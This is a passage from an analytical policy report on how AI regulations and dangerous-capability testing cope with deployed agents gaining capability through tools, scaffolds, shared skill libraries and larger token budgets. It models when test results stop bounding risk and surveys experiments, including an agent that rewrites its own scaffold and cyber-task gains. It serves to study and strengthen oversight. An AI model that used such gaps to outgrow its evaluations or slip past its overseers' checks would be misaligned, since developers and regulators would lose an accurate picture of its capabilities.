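According to its recitals, the chapter concerns providers of models "and not AI systems". Tern is an AI system. But the same recital commits providers to consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software the model may be integrated into, and the computing power available at run time.

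Under the definitions, a model can also have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", and "use" of a model includes use by others. The chapter's list of risk sources includes access to and interactions with other AI systems. Tern's debugger, its larger token budget and the library it shares with 300 agents therefore all fall under some part of the text. The chapter doesn't mention stored skills or an agent's memory, so a regulator would have to treat Tern's 140 skills as a change in capabilities or affordances, or in how the customer uses the model.

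The wording is broad enough, but the duty to update depends on what the provider knows. Tern's developer could fairly argue that one busy customer gives it no reasonable grounds to doubt its assessment. Even its duty to document how the model fits into AI systems applies only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of the details.

Two provisions could narrow this gap. When a provider runs the tests for a full assessment, it must match the scaffolds and tools people already use with similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. Once agents like Tern are common, a test with a bare command line would be hard to defend. The provider must also list the conditions that would undermine its reasoning. Tern's developer could list the spread of shared skill libraries among its customers, and would then owe an update when it learned that this had happened. This provision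 could therefore cover changes to an agent population, but only those the developer anticipates.

The warehouse company has no obligations under the chapter. In guidelines issued alongside the Code, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Tern's changes used no training compute. Mondaq explains that the AI Office oversees AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, while national authorities oversee most others. If the model's developer had also built Tern, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model.

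### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new covered model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

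The statute does not define a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and what leads them to update the framework. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law. Like that law, the amended act requires developers to review their frameworks every year and to report on substantially modified models.

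Neither statute applies to Tern. The reporting duty begins when a developer deploys a model, and the warehouse company has only rebuilt the software around one. A developer could choose to count new scaffolds as substantial modifications in its framework, but that would cover only scaffolds it deploys itself. The 10²⁶ threshold may also exclude the underlying model, as it apparently excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. The EU's presumption starts lower, at 10²⁵.

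### The dispute over six-month reviews

The second draft of the EU Code, from December 2024, set stricter schedules than the final text, and industry objected. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by a group of model providers in the German parliament's lobby register, called re-running evaluations every six months "overly burdensome". It asked for tests tied to material changes instead of "arbitrary timelines", so that safety staff could spend their time on more useful work. An unsigned paper in the same register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected that safety engineers would have to produce "redundant documentation" if companies had to report every six months on whether they were following their frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. A third paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, argued that such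 reports keep "essential personnel away from core business".

The drafters conceded much of this. They made the framework review yearly, as the model providers had requested, and the final text lets a provider skip the six-month report if nothing relevant has changed and reuse the parts of an assessment that still hold. Industry groups disagreed about the result. BSA (2025), which represents large software companies, welcomed the "additional flexibility", while CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden".

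The requirements seem manageable for the largest companies. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged even that draft's most intensive requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies". The final chapter treats 20 business days as long enough for most evaluations. If a provider ran them in parallel, a full round would take about four weeks out of every 26, plus the time to write the report. A provider whose model hasn't changed can avoid this work.

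Tying tests to material changes is reasonable if the provider can find out about the changes. The joint paper also asked the drafters to remove a reference to downstream logging (records of what happens in customers' systems), arguing that it endangers privacy and that developers often cannot see business customers' data. It suggested scanning tools that customers would run themselves, which might work if customers reported the results. Without some such reporting, the developer would have no date or record showing that Tern had changed.

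The same paper opposed a draft measure that, by its account, would have made providers use their licence terms to ensure that customers evaluated the systems they built. Of everything in the drafts, this measure would have come closest to requiring a test of Tern itself. The providers called the measure impractical and said that lawmakers had already rejected liability for downstream activities. The final chapter contains no such duty, only a recital on the importance of cooperating with downstream companies.

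## When a test result can bound later capability

No law or company policy requires anyone to test Tern in June, so the developer must rely on the February score and its ten-task margin. How long a margin lasts depends on how fast agents improve, how often the developer tests, how quickly it can act on a bad result, and how much a single new tool or scaffold can add. A short formula can combine these quantities, but only as an illustration, because developers don't publish the numbers it needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, scored one developer at 10% for evaluation frequency, noting that the developer left out such details.

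### A formula for margins and intervals

The formula measures everything in doublings of compute-equivalent gain. An enhancement worth twice the training compute is one doubling, a fourfold gain is two, and a fivefold gain is about 2.3 (the base-2 logarithm of 5). The quantities are:

- *M*, the safety margin, in doublings
- *r*, the growth in what agents can do with the model, in doublings a month
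- *T*, the months between the start of one test and the start of the next
- *d*, the months a test takes
- *s*, the months the developer needs to strengthen its safeguards after a bad result
- *J*, the largest sudden jump that one enhancement can bring, in doublings

Testing keeps pace if

*r*(*T* + *d* + *s*) + *J* < *M*

The three periods add up in the worst case, when agents start to improve just after the testers have settled on the version they will test. The next test begins *T* months later and takes *d* months, and the new safeguards take another *s* months. Agents keep improving under the old safeguards throughout. The earlier calculation for Google's alert thresholds, *r* × *t*, left out testing time, response time and jumps.

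Suppose the margin is fourfold, or two doublings (*M* = 2), and testing and response take a month each. If agents are tested every six months, the margin has to cover eight months of growth. If their abilities grow threefold a year, that is 0.13 doublings a month, or 1.06 over the eight months, which is within the margin. At tenfold a year, growth over the same period is 2.2 doublings, which exceeds the margin. Testing every three months shortens the period to five months and growth to 1.4 doublings, which is within the margin. At this rate, the longest workable interval between tests is just over five months.

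For Tern, suppose that each doubling lets the model solve five more of the 50 tasks. The ten-task margin then equals two doublings. At tenfold growth per year, eight months would add 11 tasks and raise the score from 20 to 31, just past the threshold of 30.

A jump is harder to deal with. Davidson and colleagues found that some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Even the low end, a fivefold gain, is 2.3 doublings, which exceeds the whole margin. Testing would then fail even if the developer tested every day and nothing else improved. A threefold jump would fit within the margin but leave only 0.4 doublings. Tenfold yearly growth would use those up in about six weeks, less than the two months that testing and response take.

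The formula also gives a rough check on the factor of 1.5 left over in Anthropic's first policy. This margin equals 0.58 doublings, which would last a little over four months at threefold yearly growth and about two months at tenfold. It would have needed to last five months to cover the three months between tests, a month of testing and a month of response.

### What margins and triggers can repair

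A larger margin helps with both steady growth and jumps. A sixteenfold margin (four doublings) would absorb a fivefold jump and leave 1.7 doublings, which is enough for a test every four months at tenfold growth. But the developer must then apply strong safeguards to models with only a sixteenth of the effective compute of a dangerous one, and many of those models will never need them.

In its example protocol for evaluations, METR (2024) points out that a margin also has to cover improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they steal the weights. If the weights are stolen or freely downloadable, the developer can't add safeguards to the copies, so *s* is effectively infinite. No interval between tests is then short enough, and the margin has to cover every enhancement anyone will ever make.

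A trigger that fires when the developer notices a change can shorten the wait for a test. If the developer notices within a week that Tern's token use has risen tenfold, *T* falls to a week for that change. *J* doesn't shrink, because the jump has already happened, and Tern still runs with the old safeguards during testing and response. The trigger also misses changes the developer can't see.

Testing a change before it takes effect is better, because the developer can add safeguards before any jump in capability found by the test reaches users. The EU's Code of Practice requires this when a provider deliberately changes its own model. A developer could also test every tool and scaffold it ships this way, but not the scaffolds its customers write, so the margin has to be large enough to cover the biggest jump a customer could produce.

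### A forecast of the growth rate

Whether six-monthly testing works depends on whether growth is threefold or tenfold, and there is little evidence for either figure. The most direct attempt to estimate the rate is *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024), which was part of work on quantitative risk assessment at SaferAI. It examines what happens when people combine a model released in one year with the enhancements of later years, which is also the question about Tern.

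They counted a technique as an enhancement if it cost at most a tenth as much as the original training and made the model at most 100 times more expensive to run. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the compute-equivalent gains of 19 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023. These fell into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.
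2. They scaled each gain to an imagined average task. Web browsing was worth about 20 on question answering, which they counted as two-fifths of the average, so they entered 20 × 2/5 = 8.
3. Within a category they allowed for overlap by raising the smaller gain to a power below 1. Toolformer's gain of 7, added to earlier tools worth 9, gave 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.
4. They combined the categories in a similar way, from the largest gain to the smallest, using a constant of 0.6. Two categories worth 100 and 10 would give 100 × 10^0.6, or about 400, instead of 1,000.
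5. They fitted a line to the totals over time.

The line rose by a factor of ten a year. They chose the 0.6 partly by intuition, so they also tried other values. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for their growth rates, with the same fourfold margin and no jumps.

| Constant | Growth in a year | Doublings used with a test every six months (margin: 2) | Longest interval that works |
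|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 1.3 | 10 months |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 1.8 | 7 months |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 2.2 | 5 months |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 3.5 | 2½ months |

They considered all four constants defensible. Six-monthly testing keeps pace under two of them and falls behind under the other two.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that many of their inputs are quick guesses and that the average task is not well defined. They also note that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does best, which inflates the gains. The enhancements used more and more run-time computing, so part of the trend reflects higher spending. They probably missed other techniques, and they expected this omission to roughly cancel out the error from run-time computing. Their arithmetic also has a gap, because the running total for fine-tuning data rises from 30 to 134 at a technique that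 should have added nothing under their own rule.

For Tern, the main problem is diminishing returns. The paper's trend draws on many different models, but Tern's developer needs the trend for one. The paper notes that no enhancement could practically make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so gains on a fixed model must level off somewhere. It recommends experiments that keep the model fixed and track its actual scores instead of converting them into compute.

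METR's first measurements suggest that tenfold may be too high. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4, METR's work on prompts, tools and run-time computing raised the agent's success rate only from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts benchmark scores more directly, with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation effort. But it predicts the best score by any model at a given date. Much of the rise in that score comes from new models, so we can't use the forecast to estimate *r* for an older model.

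### What a clean test proves

The formula uses the test score as the agent's true starting capability. On the most dangerous tasks, the score may be zero, which is weaker evidence of low capability than it seems.

Suppose a model makes 300 attempts at a break-in and fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, it would still fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out success rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. When every attempt fails, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

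If an agent's true success rate were 0.1%, a test of 300 independent attempts would produce no successes about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). After release, 10,000 independent attempts at the same rate would produce ten successes on average, and the chance of no successes would be about 1 in 22,000.

To lower the limit to 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs. At 5 million tokens per run, as in Tern's February test, that comes to 150 billion tokens for a single task.

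A rare success matters more when failed attempts have few consequences. An intruder on a live network may get only a few tries before someone notices, while an attacker with a copy of the target software can try thousands of times in private and use only the attempt that worked.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. Instead of checking one answer to each prompt, they estimate the probability *p* that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour. For *n* prompts with one answer each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

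1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

A few prompts often account for most of that risk. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt has a 0.1% chance of working, or that one prompt in a thousand always works. A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish these cases. The second case is much more dangerous once somebody finds the working prompt and shares it.

One method for predicting the worst prompts in a large deployment converts each test prompt's probability *p* of producing harmful output to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the top ten test prompts and extends it. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the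 forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

The method assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. The first assumption fails whenever Tern loads a new skill, because the skill's text becomes part of the prompt. A February forecast could estimate what the February system would produce in 90,000 attempts, but not what the June system would do.

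### Shared failures and shared discoveries

The calculation for 10,000 attempts also assumes that each attempt is independent, but copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model can't do the task at all and a 10% chance that it succeeds in 1% of attempts. The average success rate is again 0.1%, but 10,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing any success. A test with no successes is also more reassuring in this case, because 300 failures reduce the chance that the model can do the task at all from 10% to about 0.5%.

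A clean test result is most reliable when the model fails because it lacks something that every copy of it also lacks, since running more copies won't fix that. More copies can help if the model fails through bad luck or lacks information that one of them might find.

A shared library undermines independence in a different way. Suppose a useful trick turns up once in every thousand attempts, and each of the 300 agents in Tern's library makes 34 attempts a month. An agent working alone would need 29 months on average to find it. Together they make 10,200 attempts a month, so one of them would probably find it within days. About ten agents would have the trick after a month without sharing, whereas all 300 can have it as soon as they load the skill from the library. For the agents that didn't find it, this is a sudden jump, the *J* in the formula.

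Storing partial results makes a bigger difference. Suppose a break-in takes three separate discoveries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. An agent that starts every attempt with an empty memory has a one in a billion chance of making all three in the same attempt. If the agents save each discovery and start the next attempt from there, they need about 3,000 attempts in total, which the 300 agents would make in nine days. No affordable test that starts from an empty memory would reveal that the agents could break in this way.

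These calculations make three assumptions favourable to the agents: that an agent recognises each partial discovery as progress, that the agents sharing the library are all working on the same problem, and that a skill learned on one company's servers works on another's. If agents can't tell useful steps from useless ones, the library fills up with useless ones.

Checking seems to matter a great deal. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had groups of small models solve mathematics problems, check one another's answers, store the ones that passed and then train on them. Their scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. When Zhuang removed parts of the system one at a time, peer checking turned out to be the main source of lasting gains. But the training changed the models' weights, so the result doesn't show how much checking and storage alone would have improved them.

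An agent can receive a skill that it could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models developed new languages among themselves, and weaker models that couldn't have built such a language learned to use some of them. If the same is true of attack techniques, testing whether a model can work one out by itself doesn't set an upper bound on what it can do with a stronger model's notes. Tern already loads a skill written by an agent that runs on another developer's model.

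### The argument from human culture

Biological evolution is slow, as *Trust and Cooperation* points out, but human civilisation has changed dramatically in the last 10,000 years or so. Researchers attribute much of this change to cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out, until people can do things that nobody could have invented alone. If human abilities can grow this much with little genetic change, an AI agent's capabilities could also grow while its weights stay fixed.

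People can benefit from inherited practices without understanding them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, even though people can't taste the small amounts of cyanide that do lasting harm. An agent could likewise follow a stored procedure without being able to explain why it works.

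The genetic half of the argument holds best for recent history, because over millions of years genes changed along with culture. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the earliest widespread type of stone tool to more than three million years ago and considers how tool use and biology may have shaped each other.

A more serious weakness is that a genome is closer to the code that trains a model than to the model's weights. The connections in each child's brain change as the child learns from the surrounding culture. The human record therefore shows what can happen when the training code stays the same and every generation trains afresh on better material. Tern's weights don't change, and it can only read its notes. The human case therefore supports the weaker conclusion that stored knowledge can add a lot to a fixed learner, but it doesn't indicate how much.

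### Pope's reply and Byrnes's answer

The culture argument also appears in the debate about the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead in many fields at once and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Some people who expect this cite the sudden rise of humans as a precedent. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the precedent doesn't apply.

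Pope attributes the leap in human capability to culture, which let people pass on some of what they learned. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result, so they can't get a comparable gain by starting to keep it.

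The biology is open to dispute. Many animals have some culture, as *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage* notes, so the bottleneck was never complete. Some critics of Pope add that a similar surprise in AI can't be ruled out, because nobody understands well enough why human culture took off.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's explanation leaves out most of what matters. Progress in science or technology requires people to generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them, and Byrnes thinks Pope deals only with the first of these. Language models can already absorb and pass on ideas in bulk, but an AI that could also select good ideas and build on them without human help could go far beyond what people know.

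Byrnes tells a story about Ev, a minor god who designs humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa and then leaves them alone. Ev returns today to find nuclear weapons and video games, although the design hasn't changed. Byrnes uses the story mainly to argue that an AI's goals may surprise its designers. It also applies to capability tests, since Ev could not have used the results from Africa to bound what humans could later build. Byrnes supports testing before release but doubts that it can give high confidence about an AI that keeps learning, and puts more weight on supervision while the AI is running.

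In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. They could build on their own results only within a single context window (the text a model can take in at once), which Byrnes considered far more limited than changing the weights. Agents with persistent memories and skill libraries now keep results from one job to the next, and can delete those that prove wrong. How much this adds to their capability depends on how well they choose which results to keep.

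Pope's mechanism may fit Tern better than it fits training. Before April, whenever a job ended, Tern lost everything it had worked out, much as an animal's learning dies with it. Persistent memory removed that bottleneck. The resulting gain is probably much smaller than the one early humans had in Pope's account, because the model had already absorbed a great deal of human knowledge in training, and notes can carry less than new weights can. The gain may still be larger than a test with an empty memory would suggest.

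### How quickly skills could build up between tests

If Pope is right, a developer should mostly expect steady gains, and the formula works with a constant *r*. Pope allows two routes to much faster progress: AIs that do AI research, and AIs that gather new data to improve themselves. Pope expects the second to be limited by how quickly an AI can run experiments in a new field. Tern could run many, because it tests repairs on live servers and learns at once whether they work. An agent population trying to improve a laboratory procedure would wait days or weeks for each result. On this view, cyberattack skills need more frequent tests than biological skills, and a developer could estimate the risk partly by how much experimental feedback its customers' agents receive.

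Byrnes rejects using a count of experiments to bound what a population of agents can do. A researcher with good judgement can tell which experiments are worth running and can extract new findings from existing data. Agents with good judgement could therefore make progress in biology with few experiments of their own, so a low count would be falsely reassuring.

*Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) gives some support to this emphasis on judgement. In its simulations, populations that used knowledge of what things mean to decide what to try next built up far more inventions than populations without it. The benefit was about as large as that of learning from others. Language models start with a great deal of such knowledge, so their attempts should do better than blind trial and error.

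If each stored skill makes the next one easier to find, *r* rises between tests. Suppose growth starts at a rate of threefold a year and the rate doubles every three months. With a test every six months, agents gain 3.1 doublings before the developer can respond, which exceeds the margin of two. Testing every three months limits the first gain to 1.2 doublings, but the rate has doubled by the next test, so the same interval then allows a gain of 2.5. Any fixed interval would eventually be too long. Byrnes guesses that the transition may take a couple of years.

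Research on human groups suggests slower growth. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that cultural complexity tends to grow with the logarithm of population size, with exceptions such as music and language. If skill libraries follow that pattern, going from 300 agents to 3,000 would add only as much as going from 30 to 300. The connections between members may matter more than group size.

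A larger group can even do worse than a smaller one. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' work. Flight distance improved over successive generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. The larger groups had better planes to copy, but the choice may have overwhelmed participants' working memory. Agents with too many overlapping skills could have the same problem.

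A small population of AI agents might keep complex skills that a human group of the same size would lose, because agents can copy a skill file exactly and a library can rank files by how often they work. In an influential model by Joseph Henrich, small populations lose complex skills because learners copy imperfectly, and only a large group produces enough lucky improvements to make up for the losses. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports a criticism that this result may depend on two assumptions, about how skill varies between people and how strongly they prefer to copy the best.

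Accumulation also depends on certain conditions. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated world, found that agents built up a shared culture only when the population stayed viable, the mental load was manageable, every agent could access the stored artifacts, and the pressure to survive left room for creativity. A business that prunes its skill library and pays for ample computing may create such conditions unintentionally.

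To look for a rising *r* before its customers encounter one, a developer could give several copies of a model a shared memory, let them work in a sealed environment for three months, and run the same dangerous-capability test each month. Equal monthly gains would support a fixed interval between tests, while growing gains would mean that the interval has to shrink.

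## Experiments that add tools, scaffolds and computing to unchanged models

The formula for safety margins requires two figures that only experiments can provide: how much a single new tool or scaffold can improve an agent's performance, and how much agents with unchanged weights improve over time. Tern's margin of ten tasks out of 50, or 20 percentage points, is only a rough yardstick for the gains researchers have measured, because a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another.

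The margin a developer needs depends partly on the scaffold it tested with. Swapping a poor scaffold for a good one can raise a score by 30 points, but a developer that tested with the good one has already counted those points, so its margin only has to cover what customers can add beyond that.

### Estimates from 2023 and 2024

Davidson and colleagues drew on other people's papers instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases like Toolformer's, where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. Most gains were above 5 and some were above 20, while the one-time cost of an enhancement was typically under 1% of the original training cost.

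| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Running cost | Fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged | Yes |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged | Yes |
| Looking up similar text in a database | Over 43 on one dataset | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times | Yes |
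| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times | Yes (the second model) |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark | None | 5 to 50 times | No |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times | No |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times | No |

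The three enhancements that needed no fine-tuning all made the model much more expensive to run. With the LATS scaffold, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, although training GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, so they could not hold everything else equal, and they had little confidence in any single figure. They estimated LATS's gain on another test at about 400, using a trend line through two data points. The gains from step-by-step reasoning were also smaller when the researchers repeated the calculation with newer models.

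In March 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks such as programming, repairing servers and answering questions that need web research. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, enough for its score to level off. In METR's simplest scaffold, raw GPT-4 solved only 5% of the tasks, while the version that OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, though this increase could be due to chance.

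About three-quarters of the total gain therefore came from changing the weights. That share may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Even so, the result may explain why the earlier estimates look so large. Many of them measured gains over a bare model, whereas METR started from one that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and use tools. METR also found that the same model scored noticeably worse with two popular open-source scaffolds than with METR's simplest one.

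### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

People wrote the scaffolds in those studies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave that job to a coding agent, while the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen. The agent began with a command line and a crude editor that could only replace whole files. Each round had four steps:

1. The program picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants.
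2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a failed task and proposes one improvement.
3. The agent writes the improvement into its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% at the start. It could now edit selected lines, and it tried again if its first attempt hadn't changed any of the program's main code. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. When the researchers had the original agent write every change, the score reached only 39%, so part of the gain came from the agent getting better at improving itself.

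They also used Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark in several programming languages. Claude wrote the changes and another model, o3-mini, solved the tasks, much as Tern uses a skill from another developer's model. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. The gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that the researchers had used to pick the best version. Testing a version on the same tasks used to select it inflates its score, and the SWE-bench figure may have the same bias.

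A jump of 30 points would exceed Tern's margin, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple scaffold. OpenHands, a human-written open-source scaffold, scored 51% with the same model on the same 200 tasks. A developer that had tested with OpenHands would have started with a score close to the machine's final one.

The evolved scaffold helped a newer model even more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. But on Polyglot, the scaffold that evolved around o3-mini added only about one point for either Claude model.

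Later agents may not need a two-week search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. A customer using such an agent might never decide to upgrade the scaffold, so they would have no upgrade to report to the developer.

### Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

If stronger models need less help, a developer could leave a smaller margin with each generation. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives some support to this idea. It compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which those companies have tuned for their own models. It measures each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

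Claude Code beat METR's simplest scaffold in 50.7% of random resamples of the data when both ran Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR cautions that people normally use both products interactively, and that its adaptation of them for unattended work was still rough.

In two other benchmarks, the choice of scaffold mostly affected token use or running time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, each in three scaffolds, on 642 programming tasks. One model, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the most basic scaffold and 1.3 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment-banking work in three scaffolds and reported that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time.

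*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The range seems to be narrower for the newer models mainly because their results leave out a weak scaffold that was included for the older model. The gap between the two scaffolds used in both groups barely changed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was four points, as SWE-agent with extra tools scored 49.0% and OpenHands scored 53.0% (the second figure comes from Zhang and colleagues). With the newer models, it was 4.4 points.

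Starace (2026) registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, then tested it in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop, a team of planner, worker and reviewer, and a two-stage design that writes a plan and then carries it out. Three attempts at each of 139 questions produced 5,907 completed runs across all models and scaffolds.

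The prediction held only for the easier questions. On those, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for the stronger Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus 4.7 answered 56% of these correctly in the simple loop and 84% in the team scaffold. Other companies' models gained less, with gaps of 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

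There are reasons to discount the 28-point gap. Starace left out runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, and counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. Gemini scored 75.2% in one and 86.0% in the other.

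These results are consistent with a scaffold adding little on tasks a model can already do, while it can still add a lot on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. When a model is approaching the threshold, a dangerous-capability test consists largely of such tasks. Tern's model solved 20 out of 50, which leaves plenty of room for a scaffold to help. It would be unwise to shrink the margin just because scaffolds no longer matter on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered.

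Starace's data also weaken the case for re-evaluating an agent when a customer's token use rises. On the harder questions, the two structured scaffolds averaged between 6 and 9 tool calls per attempt across the five models, compared with 22 for the simple loop, and wrote over a third fewer tokens. A developer monitoring token use could therefore see it fall as the agent improved.

The largest gaps come from scaffolds that don't suit the job. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples, including a comparison of SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repairs, with a general-purpose scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own scaffold than in the benchmark's general one, though on only ten scenarios.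 These gaps are little help in predicting what scaffolds customers will invent, but they show how much a tester can underestimate a model by choosing an unsuitable one.

### Larger token budgets

A good scaffold can't help an agent that has run out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token budget and kept the scaffold simple. For the five benchmarks in the table, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with ten attempts at each task. In half of those attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again.

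| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

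The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

Performance improved most consistently on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also used results from 71 challenges in which an agent must break into a program or system to find hidden text. All ten models they looked at were still improving when the budget ran out at 50 million tokens.

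AISI expresses the gain as a time horizon, here the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. AISI had earlier estimated that, at the smaller budget, horizons double every 4.7 months as new models come out. At that pace, an increase from two hours to 14 would take about 13 months, whereas a customer can get a similar gain from the same model in an afternoon by paying for more tokens.

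Testing with a large token budget is inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports an average cost of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, and a maximum of under $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the model's ability.

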